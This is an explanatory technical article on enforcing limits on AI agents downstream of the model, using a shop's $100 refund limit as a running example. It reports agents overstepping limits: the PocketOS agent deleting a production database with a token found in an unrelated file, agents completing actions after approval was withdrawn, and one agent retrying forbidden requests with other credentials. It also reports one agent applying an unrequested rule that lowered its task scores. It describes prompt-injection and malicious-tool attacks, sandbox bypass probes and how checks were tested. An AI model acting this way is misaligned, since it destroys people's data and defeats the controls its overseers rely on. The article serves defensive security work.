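Controlling what a program does after it starts requires a check at a lower level. Programs use system calls to have the operating system open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a system that intercepts these calls before the operating system carries them out.

In one test of AgentBouncer, an attacker supplies a tool that checks a software patch, as advertised, but also tries to delete a system file. Both the agent's call and the tool's result look harmless. AgentBouncer intercepts and blocks the deletion while the rest of the tool continues to run.

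A typical programming task required about 28,000 decisions on whether to allow a request, far too many for a person or a language model to make individually. AgentBouncer settles almost 97% of them with a fixed profile of 60 allow rules for actions such as reading shared software libraries, and most of the rest by reusing earlier decisions. Only about eight unfamiliar requests per task go to a language model, which checks whether each is safe and necessary for the task.

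Joos and Pradel tried 340 attacks on a coding agent. AgentBouncer reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%, and the agent still completed about as many programming tasks as before. Among attacks that used a malicious tool, 89% succeeded against a set of fixed rules that examined only tool calls, compared with 7% against AgentBouncer. Another system monitored what programs did and shut them down after a suspicious action, but 24 attacks had achieved their full effect by then.

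The researchers also tested the system without the language model, refusing everything that the fixed profile didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks, down from 73%, mainly because it could no longer write to the project's files. The fixed profile alone could therefore enforce a restriction against these attacks, but it left the agent nearly useless for programming. The model restored the agent's usefulness by approving exceptions, and nearly all the successful attacks got through because it approved an exception by mistake. Many of these attacks involved steps that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

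An attacker can also influence the model that judges the requests. AgentBouncer withholds tool results from this model, but the model still reads the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14% of the time, twice the rate of the other attacks. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who revised each attempt after a refusal might succeed more often.

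Reusing decisions also creates the kind of risk that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. In one test, the model allowed a harmless program to read a system file and extended the permission to everything in a large system folder. A malicious tool later used that permission to read a different file. Such errors accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

The problem would be worse for the shop's limit. AgentBouncer can read encrypted web requests, so it could check the amount of a refund. But if the agent sent the same $60 refund request twice in one session, AgentBouncer would reuse its first approval, because it is designed to treat a decision as valid for the whole session. The first refund, however, changes whether the second is allowed.

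A developer can rule out an effect by adding a fixed deny rule to the profile. The rule overrides the model's judgement, but it matches only a request's type and destination. It could therefore block all refunds but couldn't apply the $100 limit.

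## Authorization in the system that holds the resource

Every refund from the shop's account has to pass through the payment service, so the service can stop a refund that bypasses the check in the refund tool. OWASP advises developers to put authorization, the decision about whether a caller may perform an action, in downstream systems like this one. Whether that enforces the $100 limit depends on the information in each request and on what the agent's credential permits.

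### What OWASP recommends

The advice appears under "Excessive Agency" in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP traces this risk to tools with unnecessary functions, credentials with unnecessary permissions, and high-impact actions that nobody has to approve. Three of its eight preventive measures concern permissions in downstream systems:

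- Item 4 is to give each tool the fewest permissions it needs. An agent that recommends products might only need to read the products table, so its tool's database account should have no access to other tables and no right to change anything.
- Item 5 is to carry out actions in the context of the user who requested them, with the minimum privileges necessary. A tool that reads a user's code should have the user sign in through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone on another service with limited permissions.
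- Item 7 is to "implement authorization in downstream systems rather than relying on an LLM" to decide what is allowed. It also requires that "all requests made to downstream systems via extensions are validated against security policies". "Extensions" is OWASP's word for tools.

Item 7 is of little use without the other two. If the payment service checks every request against the policy "the support account may refund any amount", it satisfies item 7, but the agent can still refund $150. Item 7 also refers only to requests made through tools, but the service has to apply the same policy to a script that connects to it directly.

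In the same list, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* covers rules in the prompt, using the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who extracts the prompt learns the limit, but OWASP says the fundamental risk comes from applications that leave authorization checks to the model. It says that privilege separation and authorization checks "must not be delegated to the LLM" because they need to be deterministic and auditable. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires.

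OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, and the entry on system prompts became "Hidden Context Exposure". The ranking used incident records for the first time. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), they made up a quarter of the score and practitioners' votes the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The votes and the data agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency. This is good evidence that agents with too much access cause trouble in practice, but the ranking doesn't measure how well downstream authorization prevents that trouble.

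HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* reports that the new edition keeps the same three causes. According to SC Media, the edition advises against using hidden context, such as a system prompt, as the only control for authorization. More generally, it tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

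OWASP has also taken on the Agent Control Standard, an open standard for controlling agents at run time that launched separately in May 2026. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can act through them. A company could write a policy once and use it with several agent frameworks. These hooks belong to the agent's platform, like the hooks in Claude Code, so the standard doesn't replace item 7. A company that adopts it still has to set permissions in its databases and payment service.

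### The argument for checking downstream

The case for item 7 rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee what the model will output.
2. Every request for the resource reaches the downstream system.
3. The downstream system can identify who is asking.
4. The downstream system can express the rule.

If these are true and the downstream system works correctly, the rule holds whatever the model outputs.

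Evidence on prompts and filters supports the premise about model output. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an attack on databases that careful developers can largely avoid. He now thinks that assumption was wrong. Better models could make violations rarer, but even a model that always follows instructions can act on a withdrawn approval if no one has told it about the withdrawal.

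Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the remedy. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that companies need faster feedback rather than more gates. But the payment service only has to recognize a refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above $100, which it can do without approving the agent's behaviour in general. Maccherone's objection is stronger for harms that nobody can list in advance, such as an agent gradually becoming too generous within its limit.

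The assumption that every request reaches the downstream system is most reliable for actions that only one system can perform. It is less reliable for data, because companies copy it. The shop may keep order records in its main database, a search index and nightly exports. A rule in the main database does not protect the other copies, so the shop has to restrict access to each store the agent can reach.

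Companies also keep many of their rules in application code instead of the database. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, point out that agents increasingly write database commands directly and so bypass this code. Suppose the shop's order-management program refuses refunds above $100, but the database behind it accepts any amount. If the agent connects directly to the database, it bypasses the limit. Kalumin and Deshpande argue that the database is the only part of such a system that outlasts agents' short-lived code, and the last place to reliably stop a bad write.

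### The confused deputy

A downstream system can check every request and still let someone do something they aren't permitted to do. Norm Hardy described an example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's shared computer had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

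The operating system allowed the change because the request came from the compiler, which had permission to write to the billing file even though the user did not. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having a right to that file. The compiler would then write the debugging output with the user's authority and the statistics with its own.

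The shop's lookup tool has the same problem as the compiler if its database account can read every order. If one customer, Ana, asks about order 1002, which belongs to another customer, Ben, the database returns the order.

OWASP's item 5 addresses this. When Ana signs in, the shop's login service can issue a signed token that names her. The harness attaches the token to each request, and the database returns only Ana's orders. The name has to come from the login. If it came from the model's arguments, an attacker could influence which customer the model named, and the database would check that customer's permissions.

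An agent that acts in the user's context can still have too much access. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* gives the example of a vice president of finance whose agent only needs to check today's meetings. With the vice president's token, the agent can also read all their email and open every document in their online storage. An instruction planted in a meeting invitation could lead the agent to misuse that access, and every request would still carry the correct user's identity. Item 5 keeps the agent from reaching other users' data, but the company also needs the minimum permissions of item 4 to limit what the agent can do with one user's access.

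Customers are not allowed to issue their own refunds, so the payment service would refuse every refund if it applied only Ana's permissions. If it applied only the support agent's permissions, it could refund Ben's order at Ana's request. It therefore has to check both that the agent may issue this refund and that the order belongs to the customer the agent is serving.

Many companies use shared service accounts, where several programs connect under one identity. If the shop's agent and its staff software share an account, the payment service can't let staff refund $500 while limiting the agent to $100. Giving the agent its own account solves this, but the service still can't distinguish between the agent's customers unless each request also carries the customer's token.

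Delegation between agents can cause the same confusion. Suppose the shop follows OWASP's advice to split tasks, so it creates a support agent that can't make payments and a finance agent that can. While serving Ana, the support agent asks the finance agent to refund Ben's order. The payment service receives a valid request from the finance agent, which is now the confused deputy.

In May, xmuruaga (2026), a contributor to OWASP's list, proposed addressing this problem in *LLM06* by extending item 5 so that the original user's context and authorization scope carry through a chain of agents or tools. In the shop, Ana's signed token would travel with the request to the payment service, and an agent along the way couldn't change the name in it without invalidating the signature. An agent that held tokens for several customers might still attach the wrong one, so the finance agent's harness should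 forward the token that arrived with the request rather than let the model choose.

### Permissions and credentials

A database role is an account, or a group of accounts, with a set of permissions. The shop could give the lookup tool a role that can read the orders table but can't change it. The database would then reject any command to delete an order, whatever led the model to write it. Such permissions usually apply to whole tables or columns, so they can't allow access to Ana's orders while blocking access to Ben's.

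The shop could add a row-level rule so that a connection serving Ana returns only rows with her customer number. A request for order 1002 would then return nothing, just as if the order didn't exist. This also avoids the problem in Microsoft's Copilot, whose refusal confirmed that a confidential project existed.

Whether the rule works depends on how the connection is set up. In the PostgreSQL database, administrators with full powers and, by default, the table's owner bypass row-level rules, so the lookup tool needs a role that is neither. Developers often store the current customer's number in a session setting, which the rule reads. If the model can run any SQL command, it may be able to change that setting and pose as Ben. The shop can prevent this by letting the agent run only fixed queries, or by giving each customer's session a database identity that the agent can't change.

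Outside databases, the equivalent is usually a token with a limited scope, which restricts what its holder can do, and a limited lifetime, which restricts how long a lost or stolen token remains useful. A powerful token is still dangerous even if its lifetime is short, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in a minute.

For files and programs, the operating system is the downstream system. The shop can run the agent under a separate account that can't open the folders where staff keep credentials. It can also restrict the agent's network access to a short list of servers. These limits cover every program the agent starts, including scripts it writes. But a network rule usually controls only which servers the agent can reach. If one server handles both harmless changes and deletions, a rule that allows the harmless changes also allows the deletions, so the server has to distinguish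 between them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

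The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to request the deletion. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway's system treated the volume's backups as deleted too. Instructions in the prompt prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing."

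*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the provider's account of the deletion. Railway's programming interface (API) authenticated the request and carried it out, as it would have for any other program with that token. The API did make an authorization decision, but the token permitted the deletion.

The two accounts differ about this credential. Crane describes a token created for adding and removing web domains, and writes that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's permissions. Abdelwahab describes an account-scoped token, the broadest kind, and lists narrower tokens that Railway already offered for a workspace, a project or a single environment. Both could be describing the same token, since Crane did not know it could delete volumes, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious.

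A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS had created its token to manage domains, which may have belonged to production. Apart from OAuth, which offers more detailed permissions, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where they work rather than which actions they allow. A token for PocketOS's production environment might therefore have allowed both domain changes and volume deletion. To limit the token to domain changes, Railway would have needed a permission for that action alone.

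Railway also protected the same action differently depending on how it was requested. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it immediately. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee had already explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the recovery period covered only deletions made through the website.

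Railway recovered PocketOS's data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay can enforce "the agent never permanently destroys a volume without giving staff 48 hours to intervene", provided the agent can't shorten it. It doesn't enforce the stricter rule "the agent never deletes a volume", because the agent can still take the database offline.

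Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. The PocketOS agent found a powerful token on the disk and called the API directly instead of using the tools meant for it, and it could have done the same with the MCP server installed. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. To prevent such direct calls, a company has to remove or narrow these tokens, or keep the agent from reading them.

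### The refund limit in the payment service

The shop can now put its limit in the payment service. For each refund request from the support agent, the service would take these steps:

1. Check the agent's credential and the signed token that names the customer.
2. Check that the order belongs to that customer.
3. Lock the order's refund record, so that no other request can change it.
4. Add up the agent's earlier refunds on the order, *R*, and refuse the new amount *a* unless *a* > 0 and *R* + *a* ≤ 100.
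5. Record the new total, release the lock and send the money.

The lock prevents the race condition in Faramesh. If requests for $60 and $50 arrive at the same moment, the service records one before it checks the other, then refuses the second because the total would reach $110. The service records the total before it sends the money, so a crash between those steps leaves the total too high. That might block a legitimate refund until staff correct the record, but it can't let the agent exceed the limit.

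The table compares this design with a running total kept in the refund tool.

| What the agent tries on one order | Limit in the refund tool | Limit in the payment service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two refunds of $60 | Second one blocked | Second one blocked |
| $150 through the goodwill tool | Goes through | Blocked, if the service counts goodwill payments towards the order's total |
| $150 from a script that uses the agent's own credential | Goes through | Blocked |
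| $150 with a staff member's credential found in a file | Goes through | Goes through |

The last attempt succeeds for the same reason the PocketOS deletion did. The payment service applies the staff limit because the request carries a staff credential. The shop has to keep that credential out of the agent's reach, or require something the agent can't supply, such as confirmation on the staff member's phone.

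If a payment provider doesn't offer a limit per order, the shop could build a small refund service that applies the rule and forwards permitted refunds to the provider. This works as long as only the refund service holds the provider's credential. If the agent's tools keep a copy, they can send refunds to the provider directly.

### Rules that databases find hard to express

The refund limit is awkward to enforce in a database because it covers several refunds at once. Most databases let developers attach a check to a table, but the check examines one row at a time. With one row per refund, it can reject a single refund of $150 but can't add up two refunds of $60. The SQL standard has included a more general rule, called an assertion, since 1992. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database that supports assertions, Oracle 26ai, and its support has significant limits.

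Developers often use triggers instead. A trigger is code that the database runs whenever someone changes a table, so it could add up earlier refunds before accepting a new one. But under PostgreSQL's default settings, two simultaneous transactions can each miss the other's unfinished change, so the race condition returns. To prevent this, the trigger has to lock something that both transactions share, or the database has to run in a stricter mode that makes simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another.

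For the shop, a simpler solution is to store the agent's total in the order's row. An ordinary check can then require that total to be at most 100, and the database applies simultaneous updates to the same row one at a time. The agent's account should have no permission to write to the refund or order tables directly, only to call a stored procedure (a program inside the database) that records the refund and updates the total together.

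Asking the model to write these checks is much less reliable. Kalumin and Deshpande gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra a database design and asked for commands to add or change data. The data had to satisfy six rules, including a limit of five students per adviser. Like the refund limit, this rule requires counting several rows. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 responses included a check for any of them.

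Listing all six rules in the prompt led to many more checks, but they were inconsistent. In 40 of 60 responses, a command that broke a rule would change nothing and report no error. Another 15 would raise an error, four contained no check and one was empty. Only one response used PostgreSQL's general solution for simultaneous changes, the stricter mode with retries. Some others used locks, but certain kinds work only if every other program follows the same convention. The study was small, and the researchers read the commands rather than running them. Still, it shows the problem with relying on each writer to enforce a shared rule, since one correct command doesn't stop the next one from breaking the rule.

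Kalumin and Deshpande propose moving these rules from application code back into the database. They built a PostgreSQL extension that maintains "constraint indexes", compact records of the information needed to detect a violation. For the adviser limit, such a record could hold each adviser's current student count, so the database wouldn't have to recount students for every change. The extension updates the record together with the data and makes conflicting changes wait for each other. In tests with up to 256 simultaneous clients, it ran up to 2.41 times as fast as the best correct alternative. The extension is a proof of concept, and the researchers wrote the code for each tested rule by hand.

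An integrity constraint also differs from an authorization rule in that it limits what data may exist, no matter who writes it. If the shop declared that no order may have more than $100 in refunds, the database would also stop a manager from refunding a $140 lamp. So the shop has to record who caused each refund and apply the limit only to the agent's refunds.

### Approvals that change before the action

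The shop may want to let the agent refund more than $100 when a manager approves. Suppose a manager approves a $140 refund for a broken lamp, and the agent reads the approval and prepares the request. The manager then learns that the customer has already received a replacement and withdraws the approval. The payment service will still pay the refund if it doesn't check the approval again before paying.

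Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes "commit-time authorization" for such cases. The downstream system checks the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the change, so nothing can alter the approval in between. It must find at least one complete justification for the exact action. A complete justification includes:

- an approval that is still in force and covers this action
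- up-to-date facts wherever the approval depends on them, such as the state of the order
- the completion of any earlier steps that the policy requires
- a match between the request and what the manager approved, including the target and contents
- a route that is still permitted, such as a workflow that nobody has cancelled

All of these must belong to the same justification. If *J* is a justification and *s* one of the required conditions, the rule is

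there is a *J* such that, for every *s*, *J* satisfies *s*

A weaker check would test only whether each condition has some justification that satisfies it. Santos-Grueiro shows how this can fail with an example about support tickets, adapted here to an order. A manager approves a refund when the order record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and the manager approves the refund again but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, and the withdrawn one refers to the current version. A system that checks these two conditions separately would pay the refund, although no approval in force covers version 8.

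If different services handle the approval and the payment, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation for one exact refund, which the payment service uses up as it pays. The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval in the meantime. If it lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the correct time, the payment can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after issue, or 32 seconds for a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second. A shop that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately would have to make reservations revocable or coordinate the two services more closely.

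Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every change a system makes this way has a complete justification when it is made. The proof assumes that every change goes through the check and that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the shop's policy doesn't list replacements, and the manager never withdraws the approval, the service will still pay for a lamp that the shop has already replaced.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approval flaws, now fixed, in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, the product still accepted an approval after a change that should have ended it, such as a change to a script's contents after someone approved it but before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, one product asked for approval of a command without showing all of its arguments.

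An experiment with five models tested whether agents notice such changes for themselves. The prompt allowed them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority when the service itself didn't check for it.

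| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The strongest models almost always stopped when they were notified of the change, so most of their failures were not deliberate disobedience. In some runs without a notice, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so no model could have known to stop. In others, the agent could have found out by checking again, but often didn't. When the service checked authority itself, it made no unauthorized changes. This follows from the design, because the service and the scoring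 applied the same rule.

Ordinary tests of an agent's ability can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools. Without protection, four of the five models made the unauthorized change in every run. The official scorer gave those runs full marks because it compared only the final database with the expected one.

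An agent can continue its task after the service refuses a request. In a set of programming tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after the experimenter silently withdrew permission to publish to production. A service that didn't check the permission accepted all 12 attempts. When the service checked, it accepted none, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published to a staging site instead, as its instructions allowed. In separate speed tests, Santos-Grueiro's monitor took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler, direct authorization check, in operations that lasted about 50 milliseconds.

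## How to test whether a restriction is enforced

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 200 invented complaints, and no order receives more than $100 in refunds. The payment service may have enforced the limit, or the agent may never have asked for more. If the agent never asked, the test doesn't show whether the payment service would have refused.

Ordinary agent tests often can't distinguish these cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample test for a research agent that is allowed to read only Wikipedia and a site for research papers. The test gives the agent the task of researching machine learning, then checks the address of each page its reading tool opened. An agent with access to the whole web could pass if it happened to choose only those two sites, which is quite likely for that topic. It would also pass if it opened no pages, or if it used a different tool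 to fetch a page from elsewhere.

Running more tests of this kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) studied Touba, a programming language for agents that checks every tool call against declared permissions. They gave seven models business tasks such as approving purchases and reconciling invoices. The records of 490 runs with Touba contain no refusals. The runs showed how well the models did the work, but gave no evidence that Touba would stop a forbidden call.

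A tester therefore has to find out whether anything attempted the forbidden action, as well as whether the forbidden effect happened:

| Attempt in the check's log | Forbidden effect | What the tester learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | Nothing about enforcement |
| Refused | None | The check stopped this request |
| Allowed | Happened | The check let a forbidden request through |
| None | Happened | Some path avoids the check |

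### The procedure

The most reliable way to get attempts is to make them deliberately. A tester can do this in six steps:

1. Name the forbidden effect.
2. List every path to it.
3. Attempt it on each path with a scripted caller, a test program that takes the model's place.
4. Remove the rule from the prompt and repeat the test with the real agent.
5. Confirm that permitted actions still work.
6. Read the results from records the agent cannot change.

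The effect should be a change that the tester can look up in the downstream system. If the effect is written as "The payment service pays more than $100 in total on one order at the agent's request", the tester knows what to attempt and where to look afterwards, whereas "The agent must follow the refund policy" is too vague to test.

Starting at the resource and working backwards helps the tester list the paths to it. The tester asks which credentials the payment service accepts for refunds, where the shop stores them, and which of those places the agent can reach. A list that starts from the agent's tools would have missed the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. Kekatos and colleagues found the gaps in their military monitor by attacking the monitor itself instead of trying to mislead the model. Two of their three probes exposed real defects.

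One way to test a restriction is to have a script always send the forbidden request, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model can be persuaded to send it. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, includes twelve such tests. In one scenario, planted text tells an agent to take a protected server out of use, and the script sends that request as if the agent had obeyed. Other tests forge an approval, change the details of an approved request, or try to use one approval twice at the same moment. The paper notes that these tests assume a compromised agent and don't measure how often an attacker could compromise one.

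The program that sends the test requests has to run where the agent runs, under the same operating system account and with the same credentials. A script on a developer's laptop might fail because a firewall blocks the laptop, or succeed because the developer has more permissions than the agent. The tester should also send requests at several points along the path. If the harness blocks a $150 refund, the payment service never receives it, so testing the service's own limit requires a second request sent directly to the service.

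While the prompt rule is in place, a well-behaved model seldom proposes a $150 refund, so the check is rarely tested. Removing the rule, or instructing the model to issue the refund, makes an attempt more likely. If forbidden refunds then go through, the prompt was the only thing preventing them. The tester should do this in a test environment, where no real money is refunded.

A real model also writes requests that the tester might not have thought of. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a set of fixed checks on the arguments that live models wrote when hostile text asked for a file outside the permitted folder. It describes this as a test of correct functioning, not a statistical estimate of security. In the shop, a model might write an amount in words, or in cents where the tool expects dollars.

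Permitted actions also need testing because a broken system refuses everything. If the agent's payment token has expired, the service will reject a $150 refund whether or not the service enforces a limit. An $80 refund that succeeds with the same token rules out an expired token as the cause.

Finally, the tester should look for the refund in the payment service's records, because the agent may say it refused a refund that it actually paid, or say it paid one that the service rejected. Even a check's decision is weaker evidence than the actual effect, so the ParseGap study recorded which files each approved command changed.

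### Probes that run before the agent

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built these tests into a benchmark called Boundary-Bench, which measures how well coding agents work under the kind of security restrictions that companies use. At the strictest level, the agent can reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains, can change files only in a small workspace, and can't gain administrator rights. Linux enforces these limits on the agent and every program it starts.

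Before the agent starts, Boundary-Bench runs a set of probes in each new sandbox:

| Probe | What it does | What failure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Attempts each forbidden operation in the obvious way | A restriction is missing |
| Adversarial | Attempts known ways around a restriction, such as connecting by numerical address, using another port or starting a nested shell | A restriction has a gap |
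| Enablement | Attempts operations that the policy permits | The sandbox is too strict or broken |

If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the attempt as an infrastructure error and starts again in a new sandbox. If a restriction didn't work, the run would measure an agent under a looser policy than the one reported. If a permitted operation didn't work, the agent might fail a task because of the faulty sandbox. The shop has an even stronger reason to stop when a probe fails, since its agent handles real money.

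A direct probe for internet access would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests. Probes could also have helped in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation that began on July 25, 2026. According to OpenAI, the models had live internet access, and the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The institute identified 19 events in which models went out of scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Probing each excluded system beforehand would have shown which exclusions depended on the prompt alone.

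Boundary-Bench's probes test only the restrictions that someone configured. Its strictest policy stops agents from changing system files but lets them read files anywhere, so a sandbox can pass every probe and still expose a secret. The adversarial probes try a fixed set of bypasses and run only once, so they can't detect a fault that appears during the task. Davidovich and colleagues say they measured how much the restrictions reduce performance and did not measure how secure the restrictions are.

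Enablement probes also test single operations, whereas useful work combines many. The researchers therefore replayed the benchmark's own solutions to all 89 tasks under the strictest policy. Fifty solutions worked unchanged. The researchers found another permitted solution for 32 of the other tasks and concluded that the policy made the remaining seven impossible. The shop could similarly replay a month of legitimate refunds.

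The test of permitted work can be wrong. In one task, every agent appeared to fail under the strictest policy. The scoring program looked for a tool in one folder, but the agents had installed it in their workspace because the policy forbade changes elsewhere. Correcting the scoring raised the success rate from 0% to 80.6%.

The study also shows why waiting for a real agent to hit a restriction is an unreliable way to test it. Under the strictest policy, about a third of runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. But for 14 of 88 tasks, no agent triggered a block. Testing the sandbox with only those tasks would not have shown whether it worked.

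### Pairing each refusal with a permitted action

Lo and colleagues tested Touba's refusals separately, using scripted decisions in place of a model. In their example, a desk agent receives invoices and a clerk agent records them with a register tool. Each test starts with an empty register and pairs a forbidden action with a permitted one:

| Rule | Forbidden attempt | Permitted control |
| --- | --- | --- |
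| Only the clerk may use the register tool | The desk agent calls the tool itself. Nothing is in the register. | The desk agent asks the clerk. One entry appears. |
| Writing needs both human approval and a write permission | A person approves, but the permission is missing. Nothing is in the register. | The tester restores the permission. One entry appears. |
| The run may include one tool call | The clerk calls the tool twice. Only the first entry appears. | The tester raises the limit to two. Both entries appear. |

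Each control changes only one thing. In the approval test, that is the write permission, so its absence must explain the refusal. If the tester had also changed the invoice, bad formatting could have caused the refusal instead.

The researchers also checked the results in two places outside Touba's log. A counter recorded whether the tool's code had started, and a separate program read the register. A "refused" entry in the log records only Touba's decision. The register was empty, which shows that nothing was written to it by another route during the test.

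These tests support only a narrow conclusion because they exercise three rules on selected paths. A program that could write directly to the register file would bypass Touba. The permitted control for the call limit recorded the same invoice twice because the rule counts calls but doesn't check for duplicates. The shop could pass an equivalent test and still let the agent refund too much on one order.

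### A rules file and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026), Dhuri studied what a written rules file does at a security boundary, with an enforcing gate for comparison. The study covered four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri wrote a 278-word file of coding and security rules and placed it in small software projects. Other runs used no file, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Dhuri turned off the products' permission prompts to isolate the file's effect.

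Three of the agents also met four boundaries. Gemini CLI did not, because its prepaid credit ran out. The boundaries were:

- a service that refused the agent's request, with documentation for an older route marked "do not use"
- an expired token, with a more powerful token in another file and instructions for a destructive command
- planted text that told the agent to send its token to another address
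- a file that recommended an invented software package for a job that needed no extra package

For these tests, Dhuri added one rule about the relevant boundary to the file, bringing it to 292 to 310 words. Each of the three agents worked on five projects per boundary, giving 15 runs for each combination of boundary and file version.

The gate stood between the agent and a mock service at every boundary except the one about packages. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, returned an error for any match, and recorded the decision. Because the gate contained no model, the agent could not get a forbidden request through by arguing for it.

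Agents attempted to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it. All five steps were run by OpenCode with DeepSeek, which sent 11 forbidden requests in total. The gate blocked every one. Seven of the requests came from a single run, in which the agent kept trying different kinds of request and more than one credential after the first refusal.

The direct evidence about the gate is therefore 11 blocked requests that never reached the mock service. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in 60 steps, so those steps didn't test the gate. A scripted caller could have sent every request on the forbidden list within minutes.

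### The error in the run script

Dhuri had planned to run the projects with no file and with the rules file, each both with and without the gate. Comparing the ungated runs would have shown how much the rules file alone reduced violations. By mistake, the script ran the no-file and rules-file groups only with the gate, and the neutral-file group only without the gate. Dhuri discovered this on November 12, 18 days after the runs ended, while reading the gate's logs.

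The gate guaranteed that the gated groups would have no violations, so the absence of violations is not evidence about the file. Dhuri could still compare the number of attempts, but the counts were three and two, a difference of one run. Each group had 15 runs, and under a rule set in advance, Dhuri issued no verdict on groups of fewer than 20.

The neutral-file runs can't replace the missing runs because they used a different file and a different gate, and they all took place later. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of the 45 neutral-file runs that didn't involve the package boundary, and the service refused them in 3 of those 7. Including the package boundary, agents completed a violation in 4 of 60 neutral-file runs.

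The gate also changed what the agents saw. Its error message identified it as a gate, which could have encouraged an agent to stop or to look for a way around it. In one project, the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it, so those runs couldn't test whether the agent would obey.

There is one hint that the rules file changed behaviour. In all five runs without a file, and in four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. With the rules file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. This does not settle the matter, because each group had only five runs and this was one of many measures.

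Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, which fits how such files work. But because of the script error, the experiment can't show how effective the advice was. Sending a scripted forbidden request before running each group could have caught the mistake. In a group that is supposed to have no gate, the request should reach the mock service, and the run should stop if it doesn't.

The study more firmly supports another part of the procedure, checking permitted work. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests of ordinary programming tasks fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI had applied a rule for preventing duplicate payments in parts of the software where the task didn't ask for it.

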